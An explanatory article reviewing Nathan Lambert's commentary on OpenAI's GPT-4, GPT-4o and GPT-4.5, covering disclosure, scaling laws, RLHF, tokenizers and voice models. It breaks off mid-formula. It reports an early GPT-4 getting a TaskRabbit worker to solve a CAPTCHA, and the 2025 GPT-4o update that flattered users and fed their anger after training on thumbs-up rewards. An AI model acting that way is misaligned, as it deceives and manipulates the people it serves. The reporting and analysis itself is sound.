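# Interconnects on OpenAI's flagship models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5

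## Who is Nathan Lambert, and what did he make of the GPT-4 technical report?

Interconnects is a newsletter about new AI models and how companies train them. Its founder and main writer, Nathan Lambert, is a machine-learning researcher who trains language models. He reviewed four of OpenAI's flagship models as they came out: GPT-4 (14 March 2023), GPT-4o (13 May 2024), GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025) and GPT-5 (7 August 2025). OpenAI has not released the weights of any of the four, so Lambert had to work from the company's documents, its prices and his own use of the products.

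Nathan Lambert works on and advocates for open AI models, so he is not a neutral judge of OpenAI, which has stopped publishing its methods. In early 2023 he was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models and datasets, where he and his colleagues were trying to build open counterparts to ChatGPT. He then led post-training for the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and since 2026 he has run Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open research on frontier AI. He also runs the ATOM Project, a coalition for open American models. He says he takes no advertising and invests only in index funds, though the firms Mercor and Arcee AI have paid him for advice since June 2026, some of it on open-source strategy.

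A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant. The main post-training method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Reasoning models, which came later, learn to write out a long chain of thought before answering, so they use more inference-time compute, meaning computation done while responding to a prompt.

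### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 98-page document, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company wrote that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard neural-network design for language, and that it was pretrained on public and licensed data, then trained with RLHF. OpenAI gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", and did not explain how it built the dataset or trained the model.

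In his Interconnects review, *GPT4* (March 2023), Lambert called the report "a dud from a scientific perspective". Science depends on other people being able to check or repeat the work, and nobody outside OpenAI could do either with GPT-4. It annoyed him even more that OpenAI had presented the report as a scientific paper. He accused the company of "science-washing" by posting a paper he thought no venue would accept on a preprint server, where it would gather citations like any other.

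Lambert praised one part of the release, the system card, in which OpenAI described its safety tests. He thought it was among the best things the company had put out, because others could use it as a guide to attack-testing their own products. It is also the source of the well-known episode in which an early GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. OpenAI had brought in experts on alignment, cybersecurity, biorisk and international security to do the testing, but Lambert also wanted ethicists and teachers, whose work the model was about to disrupt. He also asked who decides what counts as harm when the rules come from one company's terms of service, and gave abortion advice as the hard case.

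Lambert also thought that OpenAI had helped its competitors simply by confirming that GPT-4 existed, because teams can more easily justify spending on a target they know is reachable. He expected others to reproduce it at "a blistering pace". That was too optimistic, at least in the short run. Two months later, he wrote that people had mostly known GPT-4's general architecture since the week of the announcement, but that no available model came remotely close to it.

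### Reading the clues

With so little on paper, much of the review is detective work, and OpenAI's own appendices allow a check on some of it.

Lambert began with the context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. OpenAI offered GPT-4 with at least 8,000 tokens and up to 32,000, while most open models used as ChatGPT substitutes had 1,000 to 2,000. His team at Hugging Face kept having to cut prompts and conversations short. Because a long context leaves room for worked examples, he inferred that GPT-4's exam results, such as a simulated bar exam score in the top 10% of test takers, might rest on a separate prompt for each exam, filled with sample answers. His example was sample essays for AP English, a US school exam.

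He was about half right. OpenAI did put worked examples with gold-standard explanations into the prompts for multiple-choice sections. The prompt it printed, for AP Art History, has five solved problems before the real question. The company tuned its method on one exam of each pair and then ran the other once for the score. But the essay questions got much less help than he supposed. OpenAI used a single good essay from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, as the example for all of them. GPT-4 scored 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams. Lambert had also written that the field needed documentation of these prompts, and a fair amount of it was in the appendix. His remark that OpenAI had released "very minimal" evaluation beyond the exams is harsh too, since it reported seven standard benchmarks with contamination checks.

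Lambert also enjoyed the contributor list, which has 24 names under training-run "babysitting". He remembered a phrase he could not trace, that GPT-4 had "mostly trained without instabilities", and concluded that the two were inconsistent, since 24 people watching loss curves is more than many entire modelling teams in the industry. But all 24 also appear under other headings, including the leads for throughput and optimization, which suggests a rota of engineers with other jobs. Even a stable run can need overnight monitoring, so the contradiction is weaker than it looks.

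Other inferences were hearsay and he presented them as such, including a Twitter estimate of about 25,000 A100 chips for the training run.

### RLHF as style transfer

Lambert's interpretation of RLHF has lasted longer than his others. OpenAI wrote that RLHF did not significantly affect the base model's capability, which he took as confirmation of his existing belief that RLHF is "a style transfer" that changes how a model answers but not what it knows. He added that OpenAI was underselling RLHF, since a change of style could be what makes the model usable and safe enough to sell. He suspected the company of being vague on purpose.

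OpenAI supports its sentence by comparing the two models on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7%, and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%.

Individual exam scores changed much more than the average. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of this must be noise, since the twelve-point gain on the AMC 12, a mathematics contest with 25 questions, comes to three more correct answers. The choice of test also favours the conclusion. The prompts already showed the base model the format of a good answer, which is a large part of what RLHF would have taught it, and OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its method for them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. So the comparison is good evidence that RLHF added little exam knowledge, but it provides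 little evidence about open-ended work.

Two other results in the same document fit the style reading less well, because neither is purely a matter of tone. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can separate true statements from popular falsehoods, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 but improved greatly after RLHF (OpenAI had not checked whether the test had leaked into the RLHF data). Calibration, however, got worse. Before post-training, the confidence GPT-4 assigned to an answer generally matched its chance of being right, and afterwards the match was much poorer.

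"Style transfer" is still a decent first approximation of what RLHF did in 2023, but it doesn't describe the reinforcement learning that came after. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the company's reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes, which are capabilities in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Was it really a dud?

The part of the report with the best claim to be science is one that Lambert's review passes over. OpenAI wanted to know how good GPT-4 would be before paying for the full run. It trained a series of much smaller models with the same method, measured the loss (prediction error) of each on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and fitted a scaling law:

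L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, a and b are fitted constants, and c is the error that would remain no matter how much compute was used. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at partial results, and the model's final loss fell on the curve.

Loss is an abstract quantity, so the company tried the same with HumanEval, a set of small Python programming problems. This time the largest of the small models had a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the fitted quantity was the average logarithm of the pass rate:

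−E[log pass rate(C)] = αC^(−k)

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six bands of difficulty and registered its forecasts before training ended. It published the plot for the third-easiest band, where the forecast was very close. The forecasts for four other bands were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest band. On the full benchmark, GPT-4 solved 67.0% of problems, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

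That is a real finding, because OpenAI made the forecast in advance, across three or four orders of magnitude, and reported a miss. It matters for safety as well as budgets, since a lab that can predict a capability can prepare for it. But secrecy weakens even this finding. The plots set GPT-4's compute to 1 and give every other model's as a fraction of it, so outsiders can see the shape of the curve but not its scale, and they have only OpenAI's word for when the forecast was made. The calibration result is also interesting, but outsiders can't check it on GPT-4's base model. "Dud" is fair if the test is whether anyone could build on the recipe, but it is too strong for the report as a whole.

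OpenAI cited competition and safety as the reasons for its silence. It promised to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness, and said it was committed to independent auditing. Ben Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, suggested that OpenAI also had a legal motive, because a developer that hides its training data is harder to sue. Artists and companies were then suing Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, over the works in its training data.

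Lambert speaks for people who want to build such a model, while Schmidt's main objection concerns the people affected by it. He argued that training data shape a model's outputs, so nobody can judge where GPT-4 is unfit for use without knowing what it was trained on. He had grounds for distrust, because for GPT-2 OpenAI had picked web pages by their upvotes on Reddit. He credits the argument about training data to earlier researchers, among them the linguist Emily Bender, who with Batya Friedman had proposed in 2018 that language datasets should come with a "data statement" recording whose language they contain. On that view, documentation is itself a safety measure, and OpenAI is wrong to cite safety as a reason for withholding it. The argument is persuasive for the dataset but weaker for chips and compute, where disclosure mostly helps rivals catch up.

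### "The beginning of the end for their lead"

Near the end of his review, Lambert wrote that he expected OpenAI's progress to slow relative to the rest of the field, because now that it had customers, the need to supply them with tools would wear down its research teams. Momentum might make the company look further ahead for some years, he wrote, but "these days are the beginning of the end for their lead". He thought "just a little chat interface" protected that lead against a lot of open-source pressure.

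By May he saw the chat interface differently. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, had published a leaked memo by a Google researcher who argued that open-source AI would outcompete both companies. Lambert replied in Interconnects' *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*, agreeing that the models themselves were no moat but arguing that the users were. By his rules of thumb, a good assistant took at least 10,000 written responses for the first round of fine-tuning and 100,000 comparisons for RLHF. Open projects struggled to find that many prompts, and about half of those in the shared ChatGPT logs he had looked at were useless. He guessed that OpenAI and Google might each receive 100,000 prompts a day. They also benefited from habit, because people rarely switch products unless the new one is about ten times better, and "ChatGPT" was becoming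 the everyday word for talking to an AI.

The two posts are compatible if "lead" means research and "moat" means the market, but he plainly changed his mind about the strength of open-source pressure. His concession is more credible because it went against his own interest. He wrote in the May post that he wanted open source to win for "philosophical and financial" reasons.

The predicted outcome came true. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). OpenAI is now one of several leading companies and no longer the sole leader.

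The mechanism he proposed held up less well. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, which a research team in decline would have been unlikely to do. The companies that caught up were also closed and had a lot of capital. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists closed models in the top four places of the same index on 1 September 2026 and open models in the next four, and puts open models about four months behind. Lambert has since told Turing Post that he does not expect open models ever to catch up, and that their value lies in driving research.

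### Disclosure since GPT-4

On secrecy, GPT-4 set the pattern. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its partners score developers on 100 indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In its first edition, as Fortune (2023) reported, OpenAI got 48 for GPT-4, behind Meta's 54 for Llama 2 and ahead of Google (40) and Anthropic (36). So the company Lambert was scolding stood near the top of a poor class. In the latest edition Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year and OpenAI's score by 14 points. Of the six companies in all three editions OpenAI now ranks fifth and Meta last. Part of the drop comes from a stricter test, since the team replaced indicators and raised the bar on several. (Lambert had his own quarrel with the project: a 2023 post of his bears the title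 "How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency".)

OpenAI's rivals have also become less open. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers raised the issue, as Stanford University (2025) noted. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney zero for information about the model itself. Publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about the rest, as the scores of DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) show.

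How much OpenAI discloses about a model depends on the kind of release. The GPT-5 system card has many pages of safety tests but only one short section on data and training, which the programmer Simon Willison called vague "as usual". Two days earlier, OpenAI had released two models with open weights, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains much of what the GPT-4 report left out. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026) repeats GPT-5's general sentence on training data. OpenAI disclosed more in July 2026 in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a form that the European Union's AI Act requires.

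| OpenAI document | Size and architecture | Training compute | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 technical report, March 2023 | Transformer, no size | None | Public and licensed data |
| gpt-oss model card, August 2025 (larger model) | 116.8 billion parameters, 5.1 billion active per token, 36 layers, 128 experts per layer | 2.1 million hours on H100 chips | "Trillions of tokens" of text, mainly science, code and general knowledge |
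| GPT-5 system card, August 2025 | A router and several models, no sizes | None | Public, partner, user and trainer data |
| GPT-5.5 training summary, July 2026 | None | None | Over 10 trillion text tokens; Common Crawl by name; other sources by category |

OpenAI gave little away by disclosing the parameter count, since anyone who downloads open weights can count the parameters. It chose to disclose the chip-hours, which suggests that it sees no great danger in publishing compute for a model behind its own frontier. It has been reticent about data every time. Schmidt's suspicion about lawsuits would explain this, but so would a wish to keep the recipe from competitors. Even the European form leaves Schmidt's question mostly open. The form calls for the most relevant domain names that OpenAI crawled, but the company listed types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and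 "region-specific portals".

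## What did GPT-4o tell him about OpenAI's direction?

OpenAI showed GPT-4o in a live demonstration on 13 May 2024, where employees spoke to the model and interrupted it mid-sentence. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model accepts text, images, audio and video and can produce text, images and audio. Lambert responded the same week in Interconnects' *OpenAI chases Her*. He had no technical report to analyze this time, so he worked mainly from the demonstration, the launch page and the released code for the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. He drew conclusions about how OpenAI now trained its models and what sort of company it was becoming.

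### One model where there had been three

Talking to ChatGPT used to involve three models in a row. The first transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third model read the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) gives the average delay as 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Because the middle model received only text, it had no information about tone of voice or background noise, and its reply couldn't include laughter or singing.

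GPT-4o handles the whole exchange itself. Sound, text and images all become tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, whatever their kind. The app can play audio tokens as soon as the model produces them, much as ChatGPT shows a written answer word by word. OpenAI reported an average delay of 0.32 seconds, about 17 times shorter than with GPT-4 in the old system and similar to the pause between human speakers.

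Lambert considered this a bigger change than the move from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. He didn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a mixture of experts makes a text model cheaper to run, while GPT-4o changed what a token could represent. He also expected the next kind of data to be easier to add because the steps were now known: change the tokenizer, retrain, fine-tune for the new medium and check that the old benchmark scores hold up.

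Much of this was still a promise in May 2024, when OpenAI released only text and image input with text output. Image output took more than ten months to arrive, and Google's Gemini offered it first (Willison, 2025, *Introducing 4o Image Generation*). The 0.32-second delay was OpenAI's own figure. When Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) timed OpenAI's later GPT-realtime voice model in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, the first sound came after 2.69 seconds on average. They tested a different model on hard questions, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's number, but users shouldn't have expected that speed everywhere.

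### What the tokenizer gave away

A tokenizer splits text into character strings, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4 Turbo had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o has about 200,000.

A larger vocabulary has room for longer strings from languages other than English. For example, a computer stores the Hindi greeting नमस्ते (namaste) as six characters. The greeting would take six tokens if the vocabulary contained only single Hindi characters, but two if it also contained the strings नम and स्ते (a split invented for illustration). In OpenAI's own example, a short greeting in which GPT-4o introduces itself, the Hindi version shrank from 90 tokens to 31 and the English version from 27 to 24. Hindi went from needing 3.3 times as many tokens as English to needing 1.3 times as many. Because the model writes one token at a time and developers pay by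 the token, using fewer tokens makes the text faster and cheaper to produce.

Lambert described these savings as speed increases of two to four times for many languages. OpenAI had reported them as token counts, though, and only seven of its 20 sample languages, mostly Indian ones, needed half as many tokens or fewer. Spanish went from 29 tokens to 26.

Lambert was more interested in how the new tokenizer affected training. A model learns a separate set of numbers for each entry in its vocabulary, so when the entries change, the old numbers no longer fit and developers usually train a new model from scratch. He allowed a "slim chance" that OpenAI had extended the tokenizer after training, but he didn't believe it. OpenAI liked to describe the model as built on GPT-4, and he took "GPT-4" there to mean a whole training infrastructure rather than one set of weights. He accused the company of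 "gaslighting" people about how little pretraining it had redone. That was a bit unfair, since OpenAI's launch page has the words "a single new model".

He was almost certainly right about the retraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives October 2023 as the end of the pretraining data, seven months after GPT-4 came out, so at least part of the pretraining was new. The clearest statement came in 2025 from Alex Paino, who led machine learning for GPT-4.5's pretraining. Asked how many people it would take to build GPT-4 again, Paino called GPT-4o "a GPT-4-caliber model that we retrained" with methods from the GPT-4.5 research programme, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. OpenAI (2025) also described GPT-4.5, a much larger pretraining effort, as "building on GPT-4o", which suggests that the company uses the phrase loosely.

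The tokenizer is weaker evidence about sound and images. Lambert thought its larger vocabulary was meant for them as well as for foreign languages, but OpenAI presented it only as a way to compress text. On the audio side, the OpenAI researcher James Betker, posting as jbetker (2024), recalled in *GPT-4o* that he joined the project in mid-2023 to scale up speech models.

### Was the voice less intelligent?

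Lambert called GPT-4o's benchmark gains "marginal". OpenAI itself claimed only that the model matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text, reasoning and code, and improved on it in other languages, vision and audio. METR, an independent evaluator, found no significant improvement over GPT-4 on long tasks in software and research. But GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo on 21 of 22 medical tests, scoring 89.4% to Turbo's 78.2% on one set of US licensing questions. It also did much better on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, though Lambert had heard grumbling that OpenAI had tuned the model for the coding category.

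He predicted more firmly that audio would at first be "a less intelligent form of the model". OpenAI had a huge store of good written answers to hard prompts but no such store of spoken ones, and he doubted that many people would want a model to reason through every step aloud. He expected better fine-tuning to make audio about as capable as text in "months to years".

Sixteen months later, the gap between voice and text models was wide. Lin and colleagues turned 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks into speech. GPT-realtime averaged 11.3%, while GPT-4o in text mode averaged 16.5% and GPT-5 54.0%. The small gap with GPT-4o is a fairer measure of the effect of audio, though it still favors text because the text models could search the web and GPT-realtime couldn't. Most of the gap with GPT-5 comes from reasoning. GPT-5 can work through a problem and correct itself before it answers, whereas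 a voice model has to start talking almost immediately and can't take back what it has said. On competition mathematics, GPT-realtime scored 6.1% and GPT-5 at its low effort setting scored 74.8%.

ChatGPT users had to wait even longer. Until July 2026, the app's voice mode ran on what Willison (2026) called a "GPT-4o era model" in *Introducing GPT-Live*. He had mostly stopped using voice mode because the model was too weak to help him brainstorm. The replacement, GPT-Live, passes difficult questions to GPT-5.5 and keeps the conversation going in the meantime. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 45.3% for the old voice mode. The voice models themselves remain "less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking", according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026).

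So the prediction was right, and the slow end of his timescale was the realistic one. But in ChatGPT, OpenAI closed much of the gap by having the voice model pass harder thinking to another model. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe this as separating "talking" from deeper "thinking". This brings back the handoff between models that GPT-4o was supposed to have ended, although the voice model still hears the user directly. A single voice model can also reason, but this makes it slower to respond. GPT-Realtime-2, OpenAI's 2026 voice model for developers, scores 96.6% on a spoken reasoning test at high effort and 71.8% at minimal effort, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, but high effort doubles the delay to 2.33 seconds.

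### "Her"

Lambert's title refers to Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with his AI assistant, Samantha. Lambert regards the film as a warning. He wrote that OpenAI could have given GPT-4o almost any voice and picked one extremely close to Samantha's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the connection himself by posting the single word "her".

Lambert saw the voice as part of a pattern. OpenAI was giving the new model to every user for free. In its new Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, it said it was exploring whether to allow sexual content in age-appropriate settings. In a leaked pitch, it offered publishers better placement in ChatGPT's answers. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team's work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, resigned in the week of the launch. Lambert argued that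 a company can't lead the deliberation on every safety question while selling the product in dispute. He wrote that free assistants for everyone served OpenAI's mission from one angle, but assistants that turned into AI girlfriends would violate it. He now wondered whether Helen Toner, one of the directors who had briefly removed Altman in November 2023, had been right.

His best-known conclusion, offered only as "one read of this," was that products now defined OpenAI more than models did. He thought that was "okay" as long as the company was honest about it when talking to policymakers.

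Leike gave him some support on 17 May by writing that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman conceded that there was a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. Sutskever, when he left, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. OpenAI attributed free access to two years of work on efficiency. It held back audio at launch for further safety work and blocked erotic speech when the voice mode came out, at least for the time being.

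The voice became the subject of a public dispute a few days after Lambert's post. Scarlett Johansson, who plays Samantha, said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. He had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. She found the voice, which OpenAI called Sky, "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson, and that it had never meant to imitate her. It still withdrew Sky, and Altman apologised for not communicating better. OpenAI may well be right about the casting, which would answer the charge of copying Johansson. But Lambert objected to the character OpenAI had chosen to promote, and Altman's post shows that he welcomed the comparison.

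### Images, memory and a model for developers

By spring 2025 Lambert was less alarmed and more interested in how the product worked. In *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality* (Lambert, 2025), he recalled that many people had asked at GPT-4o's launch whether it was worse than GPT-4, and that he had needed some faith that it would improve. He thought that complaint was no longer reasonable. He still considered it an open question whether training on several media gives a model a fundamental advantage as it scales.

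He learned from the image feature that OpenAI gains control when the model that reads the conversation also makes the picture, because it can train that model's behaviour in one place. Previously, ChatGPT rewrote the user's request and passed it to a separate model, DALL-E, which might draw an elephant because the request had said to leave elephants out.

Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 only through its API, the service that lets other companies build on its models. It was also withdrawing GPT-4.5 from the API but keeping it in ChatGPT, where people liked it. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and separating the API from ChatGPT* (2025), Lambert took this to mean that the two businesses were splitting, with cheap and capable models for developers and personality and memory for everyone else. ChatGPT, for example, remembered his miniature schnauzer puppy. He had hedged his earlier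 claim about products, but now he wrote, "Products are the key to developments in AI right now."

The split was less clean than he suggested, because OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users a month later. The broader claim also needs qualifying. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by May 2026 (Zhang and McDonald, 2026, *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale*), and a company with that many users can't treat its product as a sideline. But OpenAI's most important release in the year after GPT-4o was o1, which came out of reasoning research. If the talking companion had been its guiding vision, OpenAI would hardly have left voice users on an old model for two years.

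### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became excessively flattering. It also endorsed users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The episode tested Lambert's worry from the year before, since a company that wanted people to become attached to its product might build a model like this.

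Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes OpenAI's explanation at length. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards answers that earn a high score, and OpenAI had added a new source of score, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users click in ChatGPT. In simplified form:

total reward = primary reward + w × thumbs reward

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a frank answer scores 8 on the primary reward and 3 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. The frank answer scores higher overall when w is zero, by 8 to 7, but when w is 0.5 the flattering answer scores higher, by 11.5 to 9.5, and training moves the model towards flattery. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the primary signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that ChatGPT's memory made the problem worse in some cases.

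Some of OpenAI's expert testers had sensed a problem, but the benchmark results and the trials on a small share of users looked good, and the company relied on those results. Lambert thought the cause was a training and evaluation error, while some respected colleagues suspected intent. People who train model behaviour at several labs had told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". He also credited OpenAI for its Model Spec and repeated his view that every leading lab should have one. OpenAI had written there that its models shouldn't be sycophantic, so outsiders could tell that the update failed the company's own standard.

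His case against malice is convincing, but retention could still influence a release even if the trainers never thought about it. By his own account, the trials on users measured engagement time as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued that people objected only because the flattery was clumsy, and that the incentive to build a subtler version remained. Lambert may have moved toward that view himself. A few months later, ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War* described an interview with him as explaining why OpenAI was "trending toward engagement farming and sycophancy", although that wording is the interviewer's.

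The update shows how a company can produce an ingratiating model without planning to, by training on what users approve of. This danger differs from the deliberate imitation of Samantha that troubled Lambert in 2024, and it is harder to spot from a demonstration. OpenAI also had some warning that users could become attached to GPT-4o. In the 2024 system card, it reported that testers were using the language of shared bonds with the model, such as "This is our last day together", and promised to study the matter. Some users later protested when OpenAI withdrew the model.

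OpenAI now tests its voice models for emotional reliance. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on prompts drawn from real conversations, compared with 0.88 for the older voice mode, a drop that OpenAI says isn't statistically significant. OpenAI chose those prompts because the older models handled them badly, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users come to depend on the voice.

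## Did GPT-4.5 show that larger pretraining runs had stopped paying off?

On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far. The company had scaled up pretraining and left out the long chain of thought that its reasoning models used. GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and it did worse than much cheaper models at competition mathematics and on a leading coding test. Sceptics took this as proof that making models bigger had stopped working. Lambert had argued against that conclusion three months earlier, when outsiders knew the model only through reports about a project called Orion.

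### How scaling can work and still disappoint

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's latest GPT models weren't showing the gains the company wanted, while Sam Altman was still saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near. In Interconnects' *Scaling realities*, Lambert replied that both could be true. Scaling still worked technically, but users, especially average ones, were noticing less of the improvement. Scaling laws predict loss, and users may not notice a lower loss in conversation.

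Some arithmetic makes this clearer. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that loss (L) falls with training compute (C) roughly as follows:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by 11%, so a hundred times the compute cuts the loss by about 21% in total. The exponent varies with the training recipe, and OpenAI's curve for GPT-4 also included a minimum loss. But even when the law holds perfectly, a company on any such curve has to multiply its spending again to get the same proportional gain.

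How much of that gain users notice depends on what they ask. In a made-up example, a chatbot answers 95% of everyday questions and 40% of obscure ones well, and a larger model raises those figures to 97% and 60%. Someone who asks only everyday questions gets two more good answers in a hundred. Lambert added that when a model is fluent, people assume it can do many other things too, so later models are often "backfilling" abilities that users had already credited to earlier ones. He wasn't sure what a better chat model would look like.

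He had heard nothing from inside the labs to suggest that scaling laws were stopping, but he wrote that the curves were starting to bend slightly away from a power law and that labs were spending more to straighten them. This concedes more than he implied, because compute is already the horizontal axis of the curve. A lab that has to spend extra to get back to the line is getting less for its money than the law predicted.

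### "Not a frontier model"

In the system card it published before GPT-4.5's launch event, OpenAI wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", then deleted the line hours later, as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*. OpenAI had explained in the original passage that it found no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with its reasoning models, and that GPT-4.5 scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities.

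Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, drew attention to the "not frontier" label, and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz explained why it mattered. OpenAI had made safety commitments that applied only to frontier models, so it could avoid them by declaring that its largest model was not one. Mowshowitz accepted OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.5 posed no new dangers, but he wanted OpenAI to state that it was a frontier model and to automatically treat any future model that used more compute than its predecessors as one. The compute rule is sensible because a developer knows how much compute it has used before it knows what the model can do.

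In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, Lambert also concluded that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, mainly because it was the biggest model the public had been able to test. He called it "oddly, ahead of its time", arguing that labs had made models bigger than they could serve cheaply and that the benefit would come when they combined a model like this with reasoning. He added that reinforcement learning seemed to work better on bigger models and that OpenAI might already be using GPT-4.5 to train smaller ones.

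He also came close to apologizing for having expected this round of scaling to have obvious effects before the costs became prohibitive. In November, though, he had warned that the next generation of models might underwhelm people.

### What the extra compute bought

The biggest gains were in factual knowledge. These are OpenAI's own scores, from the system card and from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025):

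| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short, hard factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 47% | 15% |
| PersonQA (facts about people) | 78% | 28% | 55% | – |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | – | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | – | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 38.0% | 30.7% | – | 61.0% |
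| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | – | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every row, so pretraining was still improving the model. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored far higher than GPT-4.5 on mathematics and SWE-bench. GPT-4.5 did better than o3-mini on the other coding test, so Lambert's "middle of the pack" is a fair summary of its coding ability. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same week, was stronger at coding, and Anthropic told Lambert it had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

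OpenAI also advertised fewer hallucinations, meaning invented facts. On SimpleQA, the hallucination rate fell from 61.8% for GPT-4o to 37.1% for GPT-4.5. Hallucinations and correct answers together made up 99.6% of GPT-4.5's results, so it almost never declined to answer. The rate fell because the model answered more questions correctly, and it was hardly any better at declining when it lacked the answer. On PersonQA, it hallucinated about as often as o1 (19% against 20%) despite getting many more answers right.

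The other advertised gain, emotional intelligence, was harder to measure. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type, whereas testers had preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on about 70%. The smaller margin fits Lambert's description of the earlier jump as "okay to good" and this one as "great to really great".

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, ran five public polls in which people compared writing samples from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o without knowing which model had produced them. Most voters preferred GPT-4o in four of the five. Lambert's explanation was that the current GPT-4o had probably been trained on GPT-4.5's outputs, a technique called distillation, and that OpenAI could refine a small model much faster than a large one. Five polls are weak evidence, and some admirers of GPT-4.5 replied that the voters had poor taste. But OpenAI charged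 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's output as for GPT-4o's, so it would want ordinary readers to be able to see a difference.

Lambert himself planned to keep using the model for its reliability, but he didn't think it was worth paying more for.

### How big was it?

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's size. Lambert estimated it at 5 to 7 trillion parameters, with about 600 billion active, but warned readers to put "big error bars" on the estimate. He put GPT-4 at over 1 trillion parameters, with about 200 billion active, and reasoned that five times the parameters and twice the data would give ten times GPT-4's compute.

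These figures don't fit together. The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

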